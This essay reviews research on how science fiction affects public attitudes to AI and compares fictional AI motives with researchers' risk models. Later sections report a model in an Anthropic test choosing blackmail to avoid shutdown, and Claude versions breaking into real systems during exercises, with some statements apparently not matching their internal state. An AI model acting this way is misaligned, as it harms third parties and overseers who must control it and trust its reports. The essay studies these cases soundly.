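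The two studies are easier to reconcile if we distinguish imagining a gadget from imagining a society. Both the British and the Hungarian participants found it easy to want and believe in single conveniences, such as a phone from *Star Trek* or a robot that washes dishes. The students struggled when they had to describe how people would live together in a much better world, which the British groups were never asked to do.

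### When a danger sounds like a film

The same focus groups give little support to the idea that science fiction makes people afraid of a technology. Participants were least worried about nanotechnology, which they knew largely from fiction, and most worried about GM crops, although they could hardly think of any fiction about them. When asked for examples, a few people named *Jack and the Beanstalk*. Participants' objections to GM crops were mainly about large companies, food and a lack of public consultation.

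Participants who did think a frightening story might come true usually cited real events as evidence, such as the thalidomide disaster or the invention of the nuclear bomb. Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and believed that a human clone would be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts. After the facilitator explained the research, they concluded that films had misled them and asked scientists to educate people like them.

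Those findings may not carry over to AI, which has far more famous villains than GM crops do, but they show that a person may mention a film because she is already worried. Kitzinger (2010), in *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, argues that scientists and policymakers often overlook this. In interviews and official documents, she found them blaming fiction for public resistance to new technologies without strong evidence. She calls this the "sci-fi alibi" because it gives them an excuse to dismiss people's concerns as irrational.

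Some of the Budapest students were similarly suspicious of fears that sounded like fiction. A few became more positive about AI because films about it seemed too negative, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. They infer that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film. For example, someone might dismiss a report that an AI system resisted being switched off as "just HAL again", even though the resemblance is no reason to doubt the report.

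More often, students put the danger far in the future. Many thought the worst scenarios could happen only in 100 to 200 years, if at all. This let them accept that the films might have a point without worrying about it now. Vicsek and Pinter cite psychological research suggesting that people feel less motivated to act on distant threats, and they fear that dramatic stories about the far future distract people from present problems such as biased algorithms and lost jobs.

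This argument assumes that the dramatic dangers are distant, which some AI researchers dispute. According to topontiki.gr, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic has personally estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If he is even roughly right, the students were wrong about the timing, and the films may have helped mislead them by setting machine takeovers in worlds that look nothing like the present.

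### After people had used chatbots

In 2021 and 2022, many of the students had no direct experience of advanced AI. Several had used only digital assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs, and whether AI decisions were fair.

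Their opinions about creativity also changed. Students in the first round often assumed that AI would not produce genuine art in the foreseeable future, if ever. Three years later, this assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already intruding on artists' work.

Students drew different conclusions about the films after using a chatbot. Some thought it exposed the films' exaggerations. To others, the films seemed more plausible, because the chatbot could already converse fluently and they wondered what would come next. Experience with AI didn't close the imagination gap. Students in the second round more often based the good futures they imagined on AI they had used, but those futures tended to look much like the present.

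We can't be sure that using chatbots caused these changes. The two rounds involved different students, who may have differed in other ways, and news coverage had changed too. Still, chatbot use is a plausible explanation, since the students talked about what they had used.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to older or less educated people. Earlier research suggests that young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others, and the students have probably seen more dystopian stories than older generations. Their nationality may matter less, because they mentioned no Hungarian science fiction and relied on Western films that audiences elsewhere also know. Pintér concludes from his review of other studies that science fiction's influence on the public depends strongly on context, so we should expect some differences between groups.

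### Hopeful stories or realistic ones

Vicsek and Pinter want more detailed stories about good futures with AI, not advertisements in which technology solves everything. They warn that positive visions can serve the interests of technology companies or reflect only what wealthy people want. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also mention a Future of Life Institute competition for stories set in a plausible and positive 2045.

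For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020, in fields ranging from computing to literature, about which stories dominate public discussion of AI and which are missing. Of all science fiction, the academics mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by *2001*. They complained that popular stories present AI either as a threat to humanity or as the solution to every problem, and one spoke of a "story crisis". The researchers call for realistic stories instead.

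Many of these academics wanted stories about AI in ordinary life, for example in healthcare or farming. One suggested replacing the word "AI" with "software" to see whether a story still made sense. Another said many stories about AI were going to be boring. Stories about everyday uses, such as sorting the post more efficiently, may be missing because they would struggle to find an audience.

The two proposals overlap, because the academics in Chubb and colleagues' study also wanted stories about people flourishing with the help of AI. One observed that very few young people have stories of abundance or new freedom, and Vicsek and Pinter later found much the same. The proposals differ in purpose, since a realistic story could help readers understand what AI does, while a hopeful one could help them decide what they want from it. Neither study tested whether stories would have these effects.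 Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' opinions and not the stories, and they suggest putting the same questions to the public.

The call for realism also depends on knowing what is realistic, and the experts' ideas about that now look wrong. Almost all of them considered superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, a better subject for fiction than for serious prediction. One called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense" because AI could do only narrow, specific tasks. A writer who followed this advice in 2020 would have left out general-purpose chatbots, which millions of people were using less than three years later. She would also have left out anything like the coordinated hack by 1,200 AI agents that Brumfiel described on NPR in 2026.

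## What fiction does to attitudes towards AI: surveys and experiments

The Budapest interviews did not show whether films change people's attitudes to AI. Before anyone tested stories about AI, psychologists had reasons to expect that stories change beliefs.

### How a story might change a belief

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called absorption in a story "narrative transportation". In experiments they published in 2000, people read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient kills a young girl. Readers who felt more absorbed gave opinions closer to those the story implied, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. It made little difference whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction. The usual explanation is that absorbed readers argue less with the story. On this account, a viewer of Ex Machina hoping Caleb will get out of the house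 isn't checking whether anyone could build Ava. But people who already share a story's outlook may also find it easier to become absorbed in it.

Unlike transportation, which happens during one story, cultivation builds up over years. George Gerbner, who studied American television from the 1970s, argued that heavy viewers gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. He measured total viewing, but later researchers looked at genres separately. It isn't obvious which way science fiction should shift attitudes towards AI, because HAL and Skynet are menacing, but Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, is helpful and even heroic. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, knew of no systematic count of whether menacing or helpful AIs are more common, so they did not predict the direction of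 the effect.

People also pick up information from fiction, including false information. In 2003 Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues had people read stories that contained both correct and incorrect facts about the world. Readers then used some of the incorrect information to answer a general-knowledge quiz. David Rapp and colleagues repeated this in 2014 with different story worlds, and found that people relied less on information from a fantastical story than from an ordinary one, though they still used some of it. Appel, Krause and colleagues suggest in *Meaning Through Fiction* that a fantastical setting may help readers keep the story's information separate from what they know about reality. If so, people should learn less about AI from *The Matrix* than from *Her*, which is set in a world much more like the present. But readers may already half know the answer to a quiz question, while few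 people know enough about advanced AI to notice when a film has it wrong.

### People who watch more science fiction

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, found that people who had seen more robot films had less negative attitudes to robots, the opposite of what we would expect if frightening films turned people against robots. They asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. They recruited 132 people at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, where the audience dressed up without knowing which film they would see, and the other 155 online.

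People who had seen more of the films had more positive attitudes. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes. Only three films, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, were individually associated with more positive attitudes, and only weakly. All three portray robots sympathetically. Having seen *The Terminator* or *2001* was not detectably associated with attitudes. Riek and colleagues didn't ask how recently people had seen a film or whether they had watched all of it.

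In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy found a similar pattern for technologies that don't exist. In February 2024 they surveyed 1,015 American adults about mind uploading, which would copy a person's consciousness into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable. After they adjusted for age, education and other differences, people who watched science fiction nearly every day scored about 0.9 points higher in support for mind uploading, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people who rarely watched it. For terraforming, the difference was about half a point. Following science news was more strongly associated with support for both.

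This happened even though science fiction often makes mind uploading look horrible. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man imprisons uploaded minds as servants, and in another, people can repeatedly electrocute an uploaded mind. Brewer and Cuddy draw on an idea from David Kirby, who studies science in film, that even a frightening story can make a technology look possible and exciting. Kirby's example is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that aroused enthusiasm for virtual reality.

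Brewer and Cuddy also asked how mentally and emotionally immersed people felt when watching science fiction. More immersed viewers were more likely to support terraforming and to think that both technologies would arrive. However, the researchers gave anyone who rarely watched science fiction an immersion score of zero, so the score partly reflects how much people watch. This weakens the result as evidence for transportation. The answers also don't show whether viewers accept the message of a particular story, because the question was about science fiction in general.

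### People who find the films realistic

Nader and colleagues compared viewers by how much they trust what they watch. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in their 2020 survey. The rows on relationships and optimism exclude people who gave a neutral answer.

| Belief about real AI | Among people who find AI in entertainment realistic | Among people who find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
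| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

People who trusted the films were more open to loving an AI, slightly more likely to expect a takeover, and less likely to mention jobs or surveillance. Nader and colleagues suggest that killer robots and strange love affairs make good films, while the news more often covers the loss of jobs and privacy. Another possible explanation is that people who dismiss the films know more about what AI is already doing.

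The takeover result is the weakest in the table. With groups of 455 and 175 people, a gap of five percentage points would arise by chance about one time in five if the groups didn't really differ. Nader and colleagues report a much smaller probability, perhaps because their test also included people who were undecided about the films. The result for relationships is much more secure. They describe it as nearly four times the likelihood, but that is a ratio of odds, and one percentage is a little less than three times the other.

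The last row also offers little evidence that films make people afraid of AI, since the people who found the films realistic were the more optimistic group. Trusting a film is evidently different from watching one, as people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover. More than half of respondents called *Black Mirror*, *Her* and *I, Robot* realistic, but only 35 per cent said this of the *Terminator* films.

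### Why a correlation isn't enough

None of these surveys can establish that films change minds. In March 2020, University of Delaware researchers found in another survey, of 1,900 American adults, that 67 per cent of frequent viewers of science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't watch it. The same gap could appear even if films had no effect, for example if people who already favoured AI were more likely to watch science fiction.

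People who often watch science fiction may support AI more than others do only because more of them were already keen on technology. Suppose that 100 people are keen on technology and 100 are not, and that 60 of the keen people and 20 of the others often watch science fiction. Suppose also that 75 per cent of the keen people and 45 per cent of the others support AI, whether or not they watch science fiction. The 80 frequent viewers then include 54 supporters (45 keen people and nine others), or about 68 per cent. The other 120 people include 66 supporters (30 keen people and 36 others), or 55 per cent.

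Riek and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, since people who enjoy science fiction may already be interested in technology. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, as Brewer and Cuddy did with age and education, but they may have missed others that matter. Attitudes may also influence viewing, as when someone newly enthusiastic about robots looks for films about them.

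Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same people more than once between March and October 2020 and measured how their support for AI changed, so that enthusiasm they already had wouldn't count as a change. People who followed technology news became more supportive. Watching science fiction predicted a change only in combination with other habits, such as following the news or talking about technology. This is better evidence than a single survey, but people who were already enthusiastic may still warm to AI faster than others for reasons unrelated to what they watch.

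### The case of "killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control call them "killer robots", and news reports often illustrate them with images from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment in 2018, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority, to test whether science fiction affects the debate about these weapons. People who watched more science fiction had more reservations about developments in robotics. Riek and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because they asked about robots in general and not weapons.

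Young and Carpenter's study included an experiment, but this link with viewing is a correlation, because the researchers did not decide how many films people had already seen. People who already distrusted armed machines may also have remembered the films better.

In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for the campaign was the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people. This is good evidence about the effect of the label but not about the effect of films, because someone who reads "fully autonomous weapons" may still think of the Terminator.

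James Bingaman and others tested images from films more directly, in an experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe. Participants read a text that presented AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box, whose effects nobody could control. Some also saw pictures of harmless robots or of menacing film characters such as Skynet and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Support for AI was lowest among people who read the Pandora's box text and saw the menacing pictures, and highest among those who read the progress text and saw the harmless ones. The pictures had no effect by themselves, so the menacing ones seem to have strengthened a warning that people were already reading.

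Something similar may have happened in New York. After the city's police acquired robotic dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020, the robots reminded many residents of "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which such machines hunt people. Council members mentioned the resemblance in denouncing the robots, and the police contract ended in April 2021. Nader and colleagues cite this as a reason for policymakers to know what is in popular fiction. But people may object to police robots for many reasons, and the episode may only have given them a vivid way to express their objections.

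### Experiments with friendly robots

Experiments avoid the problem with surveys because researchers choose at random who gets a story. People who are keen on technology are then spread roughly evenly across the groups, at least if the groups are large.

Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, studied 75 people who were about to meet Telenoid, a pale, humanlike robot with stumps for limbs. Some first read a short science fiction story about it, some read a leaflet of facts, and the rest read nothing. Story readers found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups. OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction, reports that they also found it more appealing. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the leaflet readers also knew something about Telenoid before they met it. Story readers also saw the robot as more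 human, and Mara and Appel think this is why it seemed less eerie.

Appel, Mara and two other researchers then ran an experiment with a full-length film. *Robot and Frank* (2012) is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who makes friends with his care robot. Twenty-nine students watched it, while another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about a man who says he has built a time machine. Both groups felt about equally absorbed. They answered questions immediately afterwards and again online about two weeks later.

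Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a care robot might do. On a five-point scale, the difference was 1.0 immediately after the film and 0.97 two weeks later. Some improvement was to be expected, because one of the items asked whether they could name several chores that robots could do for elderly people, and the film shows a robot doing chores.

The film did not make the students noticeably more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points immediately afterwards and 0.12 points after two weeks, and neither was statistically significant. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, those with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted their own principles better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one.

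Only the first link in this chain comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations, with the same weakness as the surveys. A student who already liked the idea of a care robot would probably agree both that it suited her principles and that she would use one. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of a robot may put some people off, which would explain why the overall effect was so small. They admit they may have had too few students to detect an overall effect.

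Their results don't support a strong role for transportation either. The film's effects didn't differ with how absorbed the students felt, though a study of 56 people could easily have missed such a difference.

Later experiments looked at whether it matters that a robot is fictional. For one study in her doctoral thesis, *Attitudes toward robots*, Naneva (2021) presented the same robots to some people as real and to others as fictional. People who believed the robots were real gave more positive opinions of them and of robots in general, but implicit attitudes (quick associations that people may not notice in themselves) did not differ. In another study, Naneva showed people pictures of either real or fictional robots. Implicit attitudes were more favourable after the pictures of real robots, but stated opinions didn't change. Both studies suggest that people prefer real robots, but oddly,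 the preference appeared in a different kind of attitude each time.

Naneva's results are compatible with Mara and Appel's. Telenoid is a real robot, and the people who read a story about it then met it. A story may help people feel comfortable with a machine in front of them, while knowing that a robot exists only in fiction makes them like it less.

All of these experiments used friendly or harmless robots, apart from the pictures of Skynet and Ultron. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about dangerous technology might have had the opposite effect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) offers the nearest comparison, from politics. In its three experiments, dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, though many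 had assumed they would. A film about hostile AI might similarly leave people's trust in AI companies unchanged but affect what they think it is acceptable to do about them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Whether stories of doom distract people

Vicsek and Pinter fear that dramatic stories distract people from present problems. An academic interviewed by Chubb and colleagues shared this concern, pointing out that just because people can tell vivid stories about how superintelligence might go wrong doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

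*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms as a chain of causes, and finds several links weak. For instance, critics say such talk has increased hype about AI and investment in it, but the success of ChatGPT could explain the investment, which could in turn explain the increased talk of extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract money, that alone wouldn't stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper accepts that abstract talk about future systems could distract people if it explicitly played down the harms of existing ones.

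In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, to test whether such distraction happens. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic (existential risks, immediate harms or benefits), while a control group read none. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

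In the February experiment, people who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also rated it as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, whereas if existential risks had distracted them from immediate harms, that rating should have fallen. In June, the increases were 0.25 points for catastrophe and 0.12 for immediate harms, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

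The May experiment is the only one that gave the objection any support. People who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is sensible because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would be likely to look significant by chance even if none were true. They asked the same question in June, in their largest experiment, and found no drop.

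People also worried more about immediate harms to begin with. They thought these were more likely than existential risks and that AI was more capable of causing them, though they expected both to have about the same impact. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

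This is strong evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about present harms, but it doesn't settle whether institutions can be distracted from them. A person can rate two dangers highly on the same questionnaire, while governments have limited budgets and newspapers have limited front-page space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this point about funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's results with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

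Hoes and Gilardi did not use fiction either. A film could distract people more than a headline because it holds their attention for two hours, or less because they know it's made up. Researchers have since tested messages that deliberately warn people about AI, but those tests can't show how a film affects viewers who only wanted to be entertained.

### How to test it better

Appel and colleagues' experiment is a good starting point, but they asked the students nothing about robots before the film. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a design in which participants give their views of AI before and after reading a packet of articles. One packet, called "Doomsday", is about severe risks to society. Researchers could do the same with a film, and follow people for months instead of two weeks.

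Experiments would also need many more participants. If a film raises willingness to use a robot by 0.16 points, as the students' answers suggest, an experiment would need about 1,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Experiments should also use several films, because the effect of *Robot and Frank* may be peculiar to that film.

The choice of comparison matters as well. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes experiments on whether science fiction makes people identify with all of humanity. Some participants read about people fleeing an asteroid, some read a realistic story about people fleeing a wildfire, and some read no story. The same design would work for AI. One group could read about a computer that deceives its owner, and another about a human employee who deceives an employer.

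None of the experiments described here changed only the machine's motive, so we don't know whether people's attitudes to real AI depend on what they think a fictional one wanted. A researcher could test this with two versions of a story, one in which a computer locks its owner out because it hates him, and another in which it does so because it can't finish its task if he switches it off.

People's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what they would do. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose experiments in which people encounter a simulated version of a technology that doesn't exist yet, while researchers vary its features and record how people behave. The simulation can be as simple as a written description, or it can use virtual reality or a robot boss that a hidden person controls. Rahwan and colleagues want to predict how people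 will respond to future technologies, but a researcher could also use their method to study the effects of films, by showing people different films and then seeing whether they obey the robot boss.

A weakness of written descriptions is that participants fill in whatever the researchers leave out, as audiences do with HAL and Ava. Rahwan and colleagues note that some participants may draw on science fiction they know. They regard this as unwanted variation and recommend giving people more detail. A researcher studying the influence of fiction could instead leave gaps on purpose and record how people fill them.

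Rahwan and colleagues admit that their method has serious validity problems. People today may be bad at imagining how they would feel as future users. Researchers may also imagine the wrong technology. Twenty years ago, they asked people in surveys how they would feel about using nanotechnology to improve their thinking, but nanotechnology developed in other directions. Society may also change in the meantime, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Precise numbers from such experiments could therefore give policymakers a false sense of certainty.

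For these reasons, they advise researchers to choose technologies that exist at least as small prototypes and whose effects would be moderate and quick to appear. For AI, they recommend studying narrow uses, such as self-driving cars or medical triage. Their method would work well for a care robot like Frank's but not for Skynet, because nobody can put participants into a realistic simulation of a world that machines have taken over, or follow the consequences in a short experiment.

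## How the motives of fictional AI compare with the risks researchers describe

A film that makes people more afraid of AI may inform or mislead them, depending on how closely the danger it shows resembles real ones. Fictional machines turn against people for many reasons, some much closer than others to what worries AI researchers.

### Why fictional machines do what they do

AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), hates humanity for giving it a mind and almost no freedom to use it. In revenge, it has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Skynet, in *The Terminator*, kills in self-defence. In the television series *Westworld*, androids in a theme park start to remember what guests have done to them, and some fight for their freedom.

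David, the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), acts out of love. After his adoptive mother abandons him in a forest, he sets out to become a real boy so that she will love him back. The spaceship's autopilot in *WALL-E* causes trouble by obeying an order literally. Centuries earlier, the head of the company that owns the ship told it never to return to Earth, which was too polluted to live on. When a robot brings the ship a plant, a sign that Earth is recovering, the autopilot still refuses to go back.

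Many characters have more than one of these motives. The *Westworld* androids want revenge as well as freedom, and David's makers built his love into him, so he is also doing what they designed him to do.

Most studies of AI in fiction count something easier than motives, such as whether the machine is a friend or an enemy. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) comes closest to counting motives. The study used a language model to recall 13,058 moments from 783 works when an AI or robot made a decision, and to label the reasons for the bad decisions. The most common reasons were misinterpreting instructions (14.8 per cent), harming some people for a supposed greater good (14.6 per cent) and conflicting goals (11.9 per cent). Self-preservation was the reason in 5.1 per cent of cases. Neither revenge nor hatred was among the ten most common reasons.

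If these figures are right, fiction contains many more machines like the autopilot than like AM. But the figures depend on the language model's memory, which was sometimes wrong. For example, it described Skynet as attacking to preserve life on the planet, when in the film Skynet sees people as a threat to itself. The full list of 824 sources also includes 95 scientific books, so some of the examples of misread instructions may come from people who study AI, not from novelists or screenwriters.

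Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a trained model to classify more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. In films with an AI character, that character was a villain about half the time, a share that has hardly changed in seventy years. In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) analysed the synopses of 113 films and classified the machines by whether they act as individuals or form a whole system, and whether they support or oppose humanity. A single killer robot and a computer that runs an oppressive society both oppose humanity, but they would require very different precautions.

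Andrew Maynard used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to help assemble 169 films in which AI is central to the plot for *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (Future of Being Human, 2026). The films date from 1927 to 2026 and come from 31 countries, in 21 languages. He sorted them into eight categories by the kind of future they portray and classed 32 per cent as dystopian. Another 22 per cent showed a world much like the present with AI added, and 12 per cent showed gradual improvement. The dystopian share has fallen over time, and American films were less likely to be dystopian than those from the other countries and regions he compared.

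Maynard directed and checked the work himself, but he says the categories are subjective and the study is not yet of publication quality. His dystopian category also understates how many of the films are bleak. He counts a future as dystopian only if humans are still the main characters in it, however much they suffer, and he puts films in which machines conquer or wipe out humanity in a separate category, "supersession". The other 68 per cent of the films are therefore not necessarily reassuring.

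### Goals that nobody intended

AI researchers worry less about a machine that hates people than about one with a badly chosen goal. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, a machine far more intelligent than any human has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake in designing its goal.

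The machine's goal of making paperclips has no upper limit, so it never has enough. Almost any material might be useful for making more, and the machine is clever enough to overcome anyone who objects. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips with a different one, and it doesn't need to dislike anyone to do any of this.

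Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a machine that cares about people. It would not want to become hostile, since that would be bad for them. He concludes that the choice of the first goal is extremely important, because a powerful machine would protect a good goal as firmly as a bad one.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named the two ideas behind this argument. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, a very intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily abandon the goal of making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will often pursue similar intermediate ones. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases would both have a reason to stay switched on.

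Sermanet and colleagues doubt that the paperclip scenario could happen. They tested language models on questions adapted from fiction, including one about a paperclip-making machine, and one model's answer opposed turning people into raw material. Without any special rules, the model's judgements agreed with those of human raters 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent for the decisions of the fictional machines. They argue, in what they call the "Paperclip Paradox", that a machine with the broad abilities needed to take over the world would also have the common sense to understand what its makers meant.

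This is a good objection to stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands an order, because today's language models learn from human writing and are usually good at working out what people mean. But a machine can understand an instruction without having the goal of carrying it out as intended. An accountant may know exactly what a tax law is for and still help a client avoid the tax, and Bostrom's machine could know that nobody wanted so many paperclips and make them anyway. The experiment also tested only whether the model could judge which answers were acceptable, and the figures cover only the answers on which all the human raters agreed.

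### Reasons to stay switched on

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether language models would misbehave to protect their goals. According to Fortune (2025), models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage in fictional scenarios when they had no ethical way to reach those goals. Anthropic stressed that it had deliberately limited the models' options.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes what a model wrote in one such test. The model's goal was to serve American interests, and emails revealed that a man named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model called blackmail an ethical grey area, but wrote that being shut down "would permanently end" its ability to serve those interests. It decided to use the affair against Kyle.

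Staying switched on is an instrumental goal here, at least according to the model's explanation, and nothing in this passage expresses a fear of death.

### Recklessness in finishing a task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of Claude, its language model, broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the exercise.

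Anthropic identified two main problems. The models were reckless, willing to do harm to finish the task, and their reasoning was biased, because they tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise or worked with other AI agents, and the models didn't try to conceal what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task.

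The models behaved in different ways. One recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. Another concluded at first that it was in a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour worried Anthropic most, repeatedly described its environment as a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

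Revenge, self-defence, love and a longing for freedom don't explain this behaviour. The autopilot in *WALL-E* comes closest, since it also keeps to its task after the situation has changed. But it secretly has the plant stolen to keep the ship from returning to Earth, whereas the models didn't try to hide their actions. Anscombe's man at the pump also partly matches, because he carries on with his job without caring about the people it will harm. However, he knows about the poison, while the models' knowledge is less clear.

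Anthropic had described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed their targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and there was weak evidence that some of its statements didn't match its internal state. The finding that it made no attempt at concealment therefore applies to its actions, and it is harder to tell whether its explanations were honest. Viewers of *Ex Machina* have the same difficulty with Ava.

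The evidence also comes from Anthropic, which built the models, though it has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's conclusions apply only to these four incidents, and the agents in the Hugging Face hack did coordinate with one another.

### The case against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, objects to starting a discussion of them with *The Terminator*. He calls it a fallacy to generalise from fictional evidence, even for people who know that the film isn't a prophecy.

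Part of Yudkowsky's argument is that the events that make a good story aren't always the most likely ones. He cites Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. Such an extinction may be more likely than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it would be much less fun to watch. Yudkowsky adds that correcting for such distortions wouldn't turn a story into a forecast, because a forecaster can give one outcome a 60 per cent chance and another 40 per cent, while a novelist has to choose one and describe it in detail.

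Yudkowsky also thinks that people treat films like historical cases. When told that someone might build a very clever AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He once caught himself doing something similar. In a discussion about connecting brains to computers, somebody mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection but didn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

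People who begin with a film may never consider other possibilities. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one specific future out of a vast number before looking for a reason to. The question also suggests a war between two sides, which leads people to wonder who would win rather than how the machines got their goals.

Detail makes the problem worse. In Read the Sequences' *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky describes a 1982 experiment in which professional forecasters estimated the chance of a political crisis. Those who considered a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations gave it a higher probability than others gave to a break for any reason. That can't be right, because a break for any reason includes a break after an invasion. Adding the invasion made the story easier to believe, even though it made the story less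 likely.

Suppose that a film about AI depends on five details: an army gives a computer control of its weapons, the computer turns on humanity, it starts a nuclear war, some people survive, and the machines build robots that look human to hunt them. Suppose also that each detail has a 50 per cent chance of coming true and that they are independent of one another. The probability of the whole story is then

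0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125,

or about 3 per cent. A viewer who finds each step believable may find the whole film believable too, although on these figures it would fail to come true about 97 times in 100.

The details of a good plot are rarely independent, since one event leads to the next. If each had a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have a 59 per cent chance. The calculation also doesn't justify dismissing AI risk because *The Terminator* is far-fetched. In the original example, the chance that the computer turns on humanity is still 50 per cent, however unlikely the robots are. A machine could turn on people in many ways that no film has shown, and all of them count towards the probability that it does.

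### What HAL and Skynet can show

Yudkowsky's argument works well against using a story as a forecast or a precedent, but stories have more modest uses. A story may draw attention to a possibility nobody had considered, or suggest how something could go wrong. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute makes a similar point in Scientific American: "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine."

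People can easily imagine things that are physically impossible, such as the human batteries in *The Matrix*. A mechanism taken from a story therefore needs support from outside the story, and it should still make sense without the details included for the plot.

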